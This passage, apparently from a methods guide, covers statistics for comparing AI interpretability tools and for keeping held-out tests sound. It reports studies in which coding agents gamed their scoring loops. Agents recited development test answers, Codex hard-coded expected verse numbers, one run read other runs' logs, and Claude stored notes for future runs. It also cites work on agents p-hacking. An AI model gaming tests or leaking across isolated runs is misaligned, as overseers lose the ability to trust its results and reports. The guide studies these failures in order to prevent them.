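θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. The information that an item provides about a model's ability is

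I = a_j² P(1 − P)

An item with a_j = 1 provides information of 0.25 when its difficulty matches the model's ability, but only 0.045 when the model's ability is three units above the item's difficulty. Doubling a_j quadruples the information when difficulty and ability match.

Hofmann and colleagues used these formulas to choose items during the test. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the remaining item that gives the most information at that level. They tried this on checkpoints of six models saved during training. With ten items per benchmark, they predicted a checkpoint's rank on a second benchmark that measured the same ability with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an existing method of choosing ten items. Scores also fluctuated less from one checkpoint to the next. On MMLU, the method did better than random selection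 while using one-fiftieth as many items.

Fitting the item parameters required results from 102 other models. An analyst with four tools and 40 items would have to estimate 84 numbers from 160 right-or-wrong results, two for each item and one for each tool.

The simpler correlation is just as unreliable with so few tools. Suppose four tools answer an item by tossing coins. Of the 16 equally likely patterns of results, three would sort the tools perfectly, with only the best passing, only the best two, or only the best three. In a set of 40 such items, seven or eight would do this on average. With ten tools, each item would have less than a 1% chance of sorting them perfectly. If the measured correlation for four tools is 0.9, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.45 to almost 1.

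An analyst could increase the number of tools by varying the labelling model, its prompt and the number of passages it is given. Thirty variants would give steadier estimates, but these would mainly measure how well the items separate variants of one method. Different items might be hard for a gradient method.

That possibility conflicts with the formula's assumption that a more able model has a higher chance of success on every item, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out. The paper instead places models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item also affects the chance of success. This requires estimating even more numbers. In a session, separate scores for each type of item are enough to show whether one tool does well on symptoms and another on hedging.

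With three or four tools, these statistics are still useful for choosing which items to reread. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys.

### Keeping items without choosing the winner

An analyst can safely reread a suspicious item, but deleting it because the tool they expected to lose got it right biases the comparison. Suppose tools A and B are equally good, and each gets 70 of 100 items right, independently of the other. Both are right on 49 items, only A on 21, only B on 21, and neither on 9. The analyst expects A to win, decides that the 21 items only B got right must be faulty, and deletes them. On the remaining 79 items, A scores 89% and B 62%, a 27-point gap that comes entirely from the deletions.

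The known-groups check is open to the same mistake. If two worthless tools guess on 200 yes-or-no items, the first will be right and the second wrong on about 50 of them. An analyst who kept only those 50 would have a set on which the first tool scores 100% and the second 0%. Any set built this way passes the check when it is run on the results used to select the items, so the analyst has to repeat the check with new items or different tools.

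Removing items on which all tools agree is less harmful, but it still changes the reported gap. In the 40-item table, it would raise the gap from 17.5 points to 78 while leaving the p-value at 0.039. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) drops items whose results hardly vary between models, then ranks the rest by their total information across all the models. Unlike the deletions that favoured A, this rule doesn't depend on which model the researchers hope will win. It also produces a fixed subset, so every tool gets the same items and the paired test remains possible, whereas Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive method may give two tools different items.

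### Items that share a model or a feature

All the calculations so far assume independent items. Predictions about the same model usually aren't independent, because a tool that works on a model tends to be right about most of its behaviour. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures this as the share of the variance that lies between models. If each model contributes m predictions, the number of independent predictions carrying the same information is

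n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose an analyst tests a tool on 10 models with 90 predictions each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 89 × 0.1, or 9.9, so the 900 predictions are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. Making ten times as many predictions per model would raise this only to about 99, and with 10 models it can never exceed 100. Spreading the original 900 predictions over 90 models, with 10 each, would be equivalent to about 474 independent predictions.

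Miller measured the effect on Anthropic's models and found that its size varied widely between benchmarks. For DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error adjusted for clustering was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 for MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages. Items written from one template are probably clustered in much the same way as MGSM's translations.

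When the claim concerns feature labels, each feature is a cluster. If the analyst tests two labelling tools on 50 features with 20 passages each, the simplest remedy is to average over each feature's passages and compare the 50 pairs of averages. The same approach works when the clusters are ten models, and a tool doing better on nine of them gives p = 0.021 by the coin-toss test. When there are few clusters, this is safer than using a standard-error formula. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

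### Running an agent more than once

An agent's score on the same items can vary from run to run. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists random sampling, hardware differences, environment changes and grading among the causes.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran a 95-task benchmark 23 times, and the scores had a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If two equally good agents each ran once with this much noise, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so a gap of up to 15 points would be unremarkable. Averaging five runs of each agent would reduce that gap to about 7 points. By the same reasoning, the 0.4-point gap between the top two agents in SAEScientist-Bench, each averaged over three runs, could easily be due to chance.

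Some of the variation came from the judge, which wrote new grading criteria for every task in every run. Vaghasiya and colleagues couldn't say how much, because they repeated the agent's work and the grading together. An analyst can measure the variation from the judge by saving the transcripts from one run and grading them several times.

Rerunning an agent on the same items doesn't replace adding new ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose two models each give the same answers on every run, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. Repeating the test would show no variation, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

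Miller's full formula includes both kinds of noise. If each tool runs K times on each of n items, the variance of the difference is

(ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / n

where ω² is the variance between items in the true difference, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs on the same item. For a fixed total of nK runs per tool, the second part stays the same however the analyst divides them, while the first shrinks as n grows. New items are therefore the better use of the budget. Repeats make sense when items are scarce, for instance when the analyst has only a few models with planted behaviours. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

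Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually makes up most of the noise in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the result to be significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for language models on standard benchmarks, so an analyst should measure both kinds of noise for the tools being compared.

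Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to make its answers less random, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make the comparison noisier. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, it will always answer a question correctly if that chance was above one half, and always incorrectly otherwise. The variance between questions then triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers to each question can't remove it.

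People often underestimate the total noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The real standard errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

### Signal, noise and finer scores

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) measures a benchmark's usefulness by its ratio of signal to noise. Signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, and noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints.

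They tested the ratio on the choice of training data for a large model. Developers often train small models on different collections of text and use the best collection for the large model, which works only if large models trained on those collections would rank in the same order. Across the benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in how often pairs of small models predicted the order of the large ones. Signal alone and noise alone had little relation to how often those predictions were right. A benchmark needs scores that are both spread out and stable, because widely spread scores can mislead if they fluctuate, and stable scores don't help if every model gets the same one.

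More items didn't always help. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and the 16 with the highest ratios predicted the large models' order 2.6 percentage points more often than the full set did. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of faulty questions, but the evidence is weak. Of the 20 subjects with the most errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, and about seven would be expected by chance.

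A finer score made a much larger difference. Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the correct text instead of counting right answers. On a set of mathematics problems that small models could hardly solve, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6, and results from small models predicted the order of larger ones 90% of the time instead of 51%. An analyst can do something similar by asking the predictor for a probability instead of a yes or no. If a tool helps the predictor move from 55% to 75% on the correct answer, the probability shows the improvement even though the number of right answers stays the same. Clipping a score, as InterpScore does, makes it coarser.

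To use the ratio in a session, the analyst can run each tool several times. If three tools score 62, 70 and 74 in a typical run, and a tool's score has a standard deviation of 3 between runs, the ratio is 12/3, or 4. The highest and lowest scores of three identical tools would still differ by about 1.7 standard deviations on average, and those of ten by about 3.1. A ratio of 2 from three tools is therefore barely more than chance would produce. The ratio also leaves out noise from the choice of items, which Wang considers essential to include, so a high ratio doesn't replace the paired test.

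### Separating tools on the wrong quality

None of these statistics can show what the scores measure. Suppose a set ranks four labelling tools in the same order in every run, with small p-values, and the winner writes forty-word labels while the others write ten-word labels. The longer labels may score higher because they give the predictor more words to match against the passage. The set would then reliably measure label length, and adding another 600 items would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion.

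A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the definitions the papers gave for what they measured, 47.8% were contested. The percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

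Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing any extra skill a task requires. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and a model that can solve the task may still get the format wrong. A similar problem arises when one tool produces a short sentence and another produces a table of 500 activations. The second tool may score lower only because the predictor is bad at reading tables. To check, the analyst can ask the predictor simple questions about the table, such as which feature has the highest value.

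The analyst can cut every label to ten words and rerun the task set, or add a tool to the known-groups check that is strong on the suspected quality and weak on the intended one, such as a model instructed to write forty vague words about each feature. If that tool scores well, the analyst needs different items, perhaps with hard negatives that share the vague words.

Good scores should also agree with a different test of the same property. If the analyst wants labels in order to find the features that make the health model hedge, they can use each tool's labels to pick ten features, delete those features, and count how many hedges disappear. This test should rank the tools in roughly the same order as the label test. Two unrelated tests would rank three tools identically one time in six, so a match is weak support. With four tools, the chance falls to one in 24.

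## Preventing a tool from being fitted to its own test

A task set that separates good tools from bad ones can stop doing so as the analyst uses it. The analyst might rewrite the labelling prompt until the cooking sentences pass, take features from another layer, raise the firing threshold or reword items that seem unfair. Each change is reasonable, but some raise the score on these items without improving the labels.

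### How much a search gains by luck

Suppose an analyst tries 20 variants of a tool on 40 yes-or-no items, and all of them are useless. Each is worth 50%, but its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.25/40), or 7.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

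50 + 1.87 × 7.9 = 64.8%

A variant that is no better than chance gets 26 or more of the 40 items right only 4% of the time, but in a search over 20 such variants, at least one does so 56% of the time. The best-scoring variant would still get only about 50% on new items. The table shows the expected best score for searches of different sizes.

| Items | Best of 5 variants | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
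|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 59% | 65% | 70% |
| 400 | 53% | 55% | 56% |

Real variants share most of their prompt and code, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two variants and σ is the standard deviation of one score, the expected gain from picking the best of 20 is 1.87σ√(1 − ρ). For example, if 20 variants each have a true accuracy of 75% and their results have a correlation of 0.8, any two will disagree on about three of the 40 items. The one with the highest score will still appear 5.7 points better than it is, on average. If the analyst ran the no-tool baseline only once, with one prompt, they would probably report those points as uplift.

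An agent can gain much more by using earlier scores to design each new variant. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case from machine-learning competitions. A contestant submits random answers many times, keeps every submission that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote on each item. With 100 random submissions on 40 items, the majority vote would score about 80% on those items.

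### A search that produced recited answers

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve interpretability tools against a set of tests. The tools are regression models that predict a number from the columns of a table and print a text description of themselves. The tests measure whether a language model, GPT-4o, can simulate a fitted model from that description alone.

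In one example, the data follow y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and a third column, x₂, is irrelevant. The fitted model prints "y = 2.98\*x0 + 1.97\*x1 + 0.03\*x2 + 0.01". If the question is what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the answer is 5.97. Other tests cover which column matters most, how a change in one input affects the output, or which input would produce a given output. Of the 200 tests, 43 are for development and 157 are held out.

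The agent edits one Python file, runs the 43 development tests, measures prediction accuracy on 65 datasets, records the results and tries another idea. Nine runs with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex produced 467 models. The agents were prompted not to write the test answers into a model's description without building a model.

Despite the instruction, some models printed answers to the development tests. The held-out tests exposed the problem, because these models scored high on the development tests and much lower on the held-out ones. When Singh and colleagues read the models' printed text, they often found the development answers in it. Most of the clearest cases came from the Codex run with the highest reasoning effort.

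For four of the runs, Singh and colleagues compared each model's development score with its held-out score. They excluded the models whose held-out score was far lower, and found a correlation of 0.65 among the remaining 228 points. They conclude that most of the models generalise.

The exclusion makes that figure hard to interpret because it removes the models for which the development score was a bad guide. If the two scores were unrelated and normally distributed with equal spread, removing the quarter of models with the largest drop would produce a correlation of about 0.30 among the rest. If the scores were correlated but had the same distributions, a correlation of 0.65 after the exclusion would have been about 0.54 before it if a tenth of the models were removed, or about 0.43 if a quarter were. The paper gives neither the number of excluded models nor the correlation with them included.

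A fairer rule would exclude models that recite answers, which a reader can check from the printed text without seeing the held-out scores. A large drop from the development score to the held-out score can also come from bad luck or ordinary overfitting, and an analyst needs those cases in the data to judge how far to trust a development score. It would be better still to report the correlation both with and without the models that recite answers.

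The two sets of tests also differ in their mix of categories. Singh and colleagues describe the split as random, but the held-out set has 26 or 27 tests from each of six categories, while the development set has between 2 and 17 from each. A model could therefore score lower on the held-out tests just because their mix is harder for it. However, some held-out tests use the same kinds of function as the development tests, such as exponential decay, so a trick that suits one of those functions might also work on the held-out tests.

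Even a held-out score goes up by luck if researchers use it to choose among many models. One evolved model passed 80% of the held-out tests, compared with 69% for ordinary linear regression, the best of 16 existing methods. With 157 tests and a pass rate of 70%, the standard error is 3.7 points. The best of 467 equally good, independent models would therefore appear about 11 points better than it is. Real models often pass and fail the same tests, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

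Better evidence comes from a benchmark that the search never used. Singh and colleagues gave ten of the best models to four data-analysis agents and tested them on 13 datasets from BLADE, which compares an agent's analysis with one by human experts. The agents' average ratings rose by between 8% and 73%. Recommending existing interpretability packages in the same words changed the ratings by at most 3.4% for the agents whose results the paper breaks down, so the recommendation alone didn't cause the gain. GPT-4o graded these analyses too, but it had a human analysis to compare them with.

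### Splitting by feature, template or model

The basic defence is to divide the items into a development set, for adjusting the tool, and a held-out set, for the final score. The split fails if near-copies of an item are in both sets. If 40 items come from ten templates, four from each, and the analyst assigns 20 at random to each set, about 89% of the held-out items will share a template with at least one development item. A prompt that exploits the wording of a template will then score well on both sets.

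The analyst should therefore assign whole groups, and the claim determines which groups:

- If the claim is that existing labels work on new text, all passages from one template or source go to the same side.
- If the claim is that a labelling tool works on new features, all passages for one feature go to the same side.
- If the claim is that a tool works on new models, all items about one model go to the same side.

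MIB follows the first rule, since its sets share no templates or names. Zhong and colleagues did something similar to the third when they tuned Pando's automated search on car models and checked it on two other subjects.

Group splits leave fewer independent units for the final score. With ten models, for example, the analyst might tune on four and have only six left for the test. Even a simple split makes the score from a small set less precise. If a tool is right 75% of the time, the standard error of its score is 6.8 points on 40 items and 9.7 points on 20. Writing more items is usually better than testing on the ones used for tuning.

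### What agents do when they can see the answers

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, July 2026) compared coding agents before and after the researchers blocked their access to the answers. The agents worked in the same loop as an agent tuning a tool during an analysis session, though their task was unrelated to interpretability. Each agent had to write a program that reads an automatic transcript of someone reciting the Quran, identifies the verses, and splits the transcript by verse. The program also had to reject recordings that weren't recitations.

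Claude Code and Codex each did three runs, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. An agent changed its program, ran a fixed scoring script, and kept the change if the error fell. The first study had no held-out set, and the script printed the expected verses whenever the program got a recording wrong.

All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and declined to write special cases for individual recordings. Codex was modestly ahead at that point and continued, and much of its later progress came from special cases. One of its programs contained a garbled transcript and the number of the verse it came from. The researchers found 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers written directly into Codex's final programs and none in Claude's.

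They then held out 107 of the 258 recordings, removed the expected verses from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out set, and isolated the runs from each other. The table shows average errors over three runs. Lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
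| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, without the rejection part | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex's second set of programs contained no memorised verse numbers, and its large lead disappeared. It did worse than Claude on the full held-out score, but only because one Codex program accepted one of the only two held-out recordings that weren't recitations, which added 0.5 to its error. Codex was better and more consistent at identifying and splitting verses.

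A tool whose score falls sharply on new items can still do as well on them as one whose score falls less, which complicates the usual advice to distrust such tools. On new items, the error of Codex's best run rose from 0.008 to 0.079 and that of Claude's best run rose from 0.044 to 0.080, so Codex had overfitted more but still did as well. The analyst should choose by the held-out score and treat a large drop as a reason to investigate.

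Askarbekuly and colleagues are careful about what caused the memorised answers to disappear, but their summary, that memorisation "vanishes with one paragraph of disclosure", goes further than the evidence because they made all four changes at once. They also did only three runs per agent on one task, ran the two agents on different days, and used one agent that had helped to write the test software. The evidence for the memorised answers themselves is solid, because anyone can count them in the published programs.

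Attempts at the second study also went wrong in ways that instructions hadn't anticipated. One Codex run read the logs of earlier runs and another agent's unfinished program through a shared version-control database. Claude twice saved notes for "future runs" in its permanent memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and started each new one from a fresh copy that contained no history and no test data. They draw five rules from these failures:

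1. Hold out data that the loop never touches, score the final program yourself, and report the gap between the two scores.
2. Keep correct answers out of failure reports.
3. Isolate runs by how they are set up, since telling an agent not to look isn't enough.
4. Check the agent's own memory, settings and account for information that passes between runs.
5. Report the parts of a score separately, and write down hypotheses in advance.

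The second rule protects less in a test of feature labels. A failure report can show that a program chose the wrong verse without revealing the right one, but if it shows that "fires" was wrong, the answer must be "doesn't fire". Even the total alone can reveal answers, because an agent can change one prediction and see whether the total rises or falls. With yes-or-no items, the analyst should assume that an agent can learn every answer in the development set.

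### Putting held-out items out of reach

An agent with access to a notebook can print any variable in the notebook's memory, including an answer key, and an agent that can run commands can open most files on the machine. The held-out items therefore belong in a separate process or on another machine that the agent has no permission to read. Singh and colleagues suggest offering tests only through an interface, so that the agent never sees the questions or expected answers as text. This slows debugging, because the agent can't read the items it failed.

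It takes less work to create the held-out items after the tool is final. For feature labels, the analyst can collect new passages and measure the activations in minutes, and the items can't leak into development because they don't exist yet. However, someone who already knows the tool's weaknesses may write easier items. To prevent this, the analyst fixes the procedure for creating items at the start, including the sources of text, the number of items of each type and the rule for hard negatives. If an agent writes the passages, it should be a new one that can see the procedure but not the tool or its development score.

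Fresh items work less well when measuring them takes a lot of sampling, such as 30 responses to each edited prompt. In that case the analyst can write all the edits early, store them out of reach, and sample the responses at the end.

### Asking a held-out set more than one question

An analyst who looks at the held-out score, changes the tool and looks again is using the held-out set for development. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes unrelated to its label. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

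Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. For each variant:

1. The program computes the score on the development set and the score on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the development score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
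4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

As long as a variant generalises, the analyst learns only that the two scores are close, which reveals very little about individual held-out items. In the simulation, a threshold of 4 percentage points prevented the overfitting.

The formal guarantee requires about 1.1 million held-out items to ensure, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, that 20 answers are all within 10 points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with looser ones. But looser settings don't help a small set much, because chance differences between the two scores can exceed the threshold. If a tool is right 75% of the time and hasn't overfitted, its two scores will differ by more than 4 points about 70% of the time with 40 items in each set, and about 18% of the time with 400.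 A threshold of two standard deviations would be 19 points for 40 items and 6 points for 400, and any smaller overfitting would usually go unnoticed.

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, stores the best score so far. When a new variant beats that score by a set margin, the Ladder returns the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so the analyst can't tell a slightly better variant from a much worse one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains this design by the "leaderboard principle", that a researcher only cares whether a model beats the previous best.

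In the version of the Ladder without a fixed margin, a new score must exceed the best so far by more than s/√n, where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two variants. Suppose the best variant gets 30 of 40 items right, and a new one gets five of the other ten right but loses two of the 30. The new variant is 7.5 points better, s is 0.42 and the margin is 6.6 points, so the Ladder reports 82.5%. If the new variant had gained only four items and lost two, its 5-point lead would have been below the margin of 6.1 points, and the Ladder would have reported 75% again.

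This margin is only about one standard error, so many useless changes pass it. Blum and Hardt compare it to a significance level of roughly 0.15 and call their use of the test mainly heuristic. With the 20 useless variants on 40 items, the final score announced under the Ladder would average about 61%, compared with 65% for taking the best score. The formal guarantee for 20 variants is also weak. With 95% confidence, the announced score is within about 42 points of the true score for 400 items and 94 points for 40.

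The Ladder is much better at stopping an agent from combining many small hints. Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack against a leaderboard with 4,000 items. An ordinary leaderboard, which shows every score almost exactly, became more misleading as submissions increased. The Ladder's error stayed within the error expected from picking the best of that many random submissions.

Reusing a test doesn't always do noticeable damage. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, they found that the ordinary leaderboard had hardly overfitted and that the Ladder ranked the teams almost identically. They suggest that people who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. That doesn't apply to an agent that makes many small changes and keeps every one that raises the score.

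Using several agents can also defeat the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds it fairly robust to many submissions but possibly vulnerable to many accounts. Three agents with separate Ladders are like three accounts, so they should share one Ladder.

With 40 items, neither algorithm is worth setting up, and the analyst should use the held-out set once. With 400, the Ladder's rule is an easy way to run a few intermediate checks, but the final score should still come from items not yet used to test any variant.

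### Writing the claim down first and logging every variant

A held-out set can't protect against an analyst who changes the question after seeing the result. If the labels fail on everyday text, the analyst may be tempted to report only the medical passages, or to switch from accuracy to AUROC. Researchers call it p-hacking when someone tries different analyses until one gives a significant result.

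Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that language models make p-hacking easy, because a researcher can adjust the prompt, decoding parameters or output format until the desired result appears. Preregistering means recording the hypothesis and analysis before seeing the data, and their title proposes doing this for a later model. An analyst could similarly tune with one predictor model and name another in advance for the final score. In a related check, Singh and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.4, regrade 41 of their models. Its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83, though it was stricter overall.

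Coding agents may p-hack too. Singh and colleagues list p-hacking with language models among the documented failures of automated data analysis, citing *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026). That paper treats p-hacking together with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Analysts therefore have reason not to tell the agent which tool they hope will win, and to have the scoring program keep the log, since an agent's own account may leave out failed analyses.

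The analyst writes down a claim that specifies the tool, the items, the score, the baseline and the smallest difference that matters. A stopping rule sets when the search ends and how many items the final test will use. Without one, an analyst might add items in batches and stop as soon as the result is significant. Checking a standard test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false positive about 14% of the time. A stopping rule may force the analyst to stop just before a promising idea, which then has to wait for a new test.

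Askarbekuly and colleagues recorded three hypotheses before their second study. They expected Codex's programs to transfer badly, but the core of those programs transferred best. Because they had recorded this prediction, readers can see that the result surprised them and that they didn't invent the explanation afterwards.

The log should contain every variant, including the ones that crashed or scored badly. A reader who sees only "65% on 40 items" might be impressed, but one who also sees that it was the best of 20 variants can work out that the best of 20 useless ones would do as well. The log should also include changes to the items, because rewording an item that the tool failed can raise the score just as changing the tool can. In the Quran study, every experiment was a separate commit in version control, which preserved the exact code behind each score. Software can do this automatically,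 so it takes little effort.

### A protocol for one session

Suppose the analyst wants to know whether a new labelling prompt is better than the current one. They have 60 features in the same layer of the health model and 20 passages for each.

1. **Write the claim.** "On features it wasn't tuned on, the new prompt's labels have a mean AUROC at least 0.05 higher than the current prompt's." Add the limits, such as 20 variants or one hour.
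2. **Split by feature.** Assign 20 features at random to development and 40 to the held-out set. Put the held-out passages where the agent can't read them, and record a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits it.
3. **Test the set.** Run the no-tool baseline, the negative controls and the known-groups check on the development features. Repair faulty items now, before tuning begins.
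4. **Tune.** Let the agent work on the development features through a scoring program that logs every call. Give the current prompt a share of the 20 variants as well, so that both sides get the benefit of a search.
5. **Freeze.** At the limit, choose one variant of each prompt by its development score. Save the code, the prompts, the layer, the firing threshold and the settings of every model involved.
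6. **Read the winner.** Look for recited answers, names of particular features or wording copied from the items. Disqualify a prompt for these reasons now, before anyone knows its held-out score.
7. **Score once.** Run both prompts and a shuffled control on the 40 held-out features, and compare the prompts feature by feature.
8. **Report the result.** If the claim fails, say so. The analyst can then use the held-out features for development, but the next claim needs new ones.

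If a crash interrupts step 7, the analyst can rerun the same frozen code and note the crash, but changing the prompt to improve a bad score would turn the held-out features into development features.

The record below fits on one page and should stay with the score wherever the analyst reports it. The numbers are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim, written before tuning | New prompt at least 0.05 better in mean AUROC |
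| Models | Health model, labelling model and predictor, with versions |
| Items | 20 development and 40 held-out features, 20 passages each, split by feature |
| Variants tried | 12 of the new prompt, 8 of the current one |
| Development AUROC | New 0.88, current 0.80 |
| Held-out AUROC | New 0.83, current 0.79 |
| Held-out difference | 0.04, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Shuffled control | 0.51 |
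| Uses of the held-out set | 1 |
| Changes to items | Two development passages reworded before tuning, none after |
| Files | Hash of the held-out items, full log, frozen code |
| Result | Claim not met |

In this example the new prompt is probably better than the current one, because the whole interval is above zero. But its lead shrank from 0.08 on the development features to 0.04, which is below the 0.05 the analyst had decided would matter. Without the written claim, an analyst could easily have reported the same numbers as a success.
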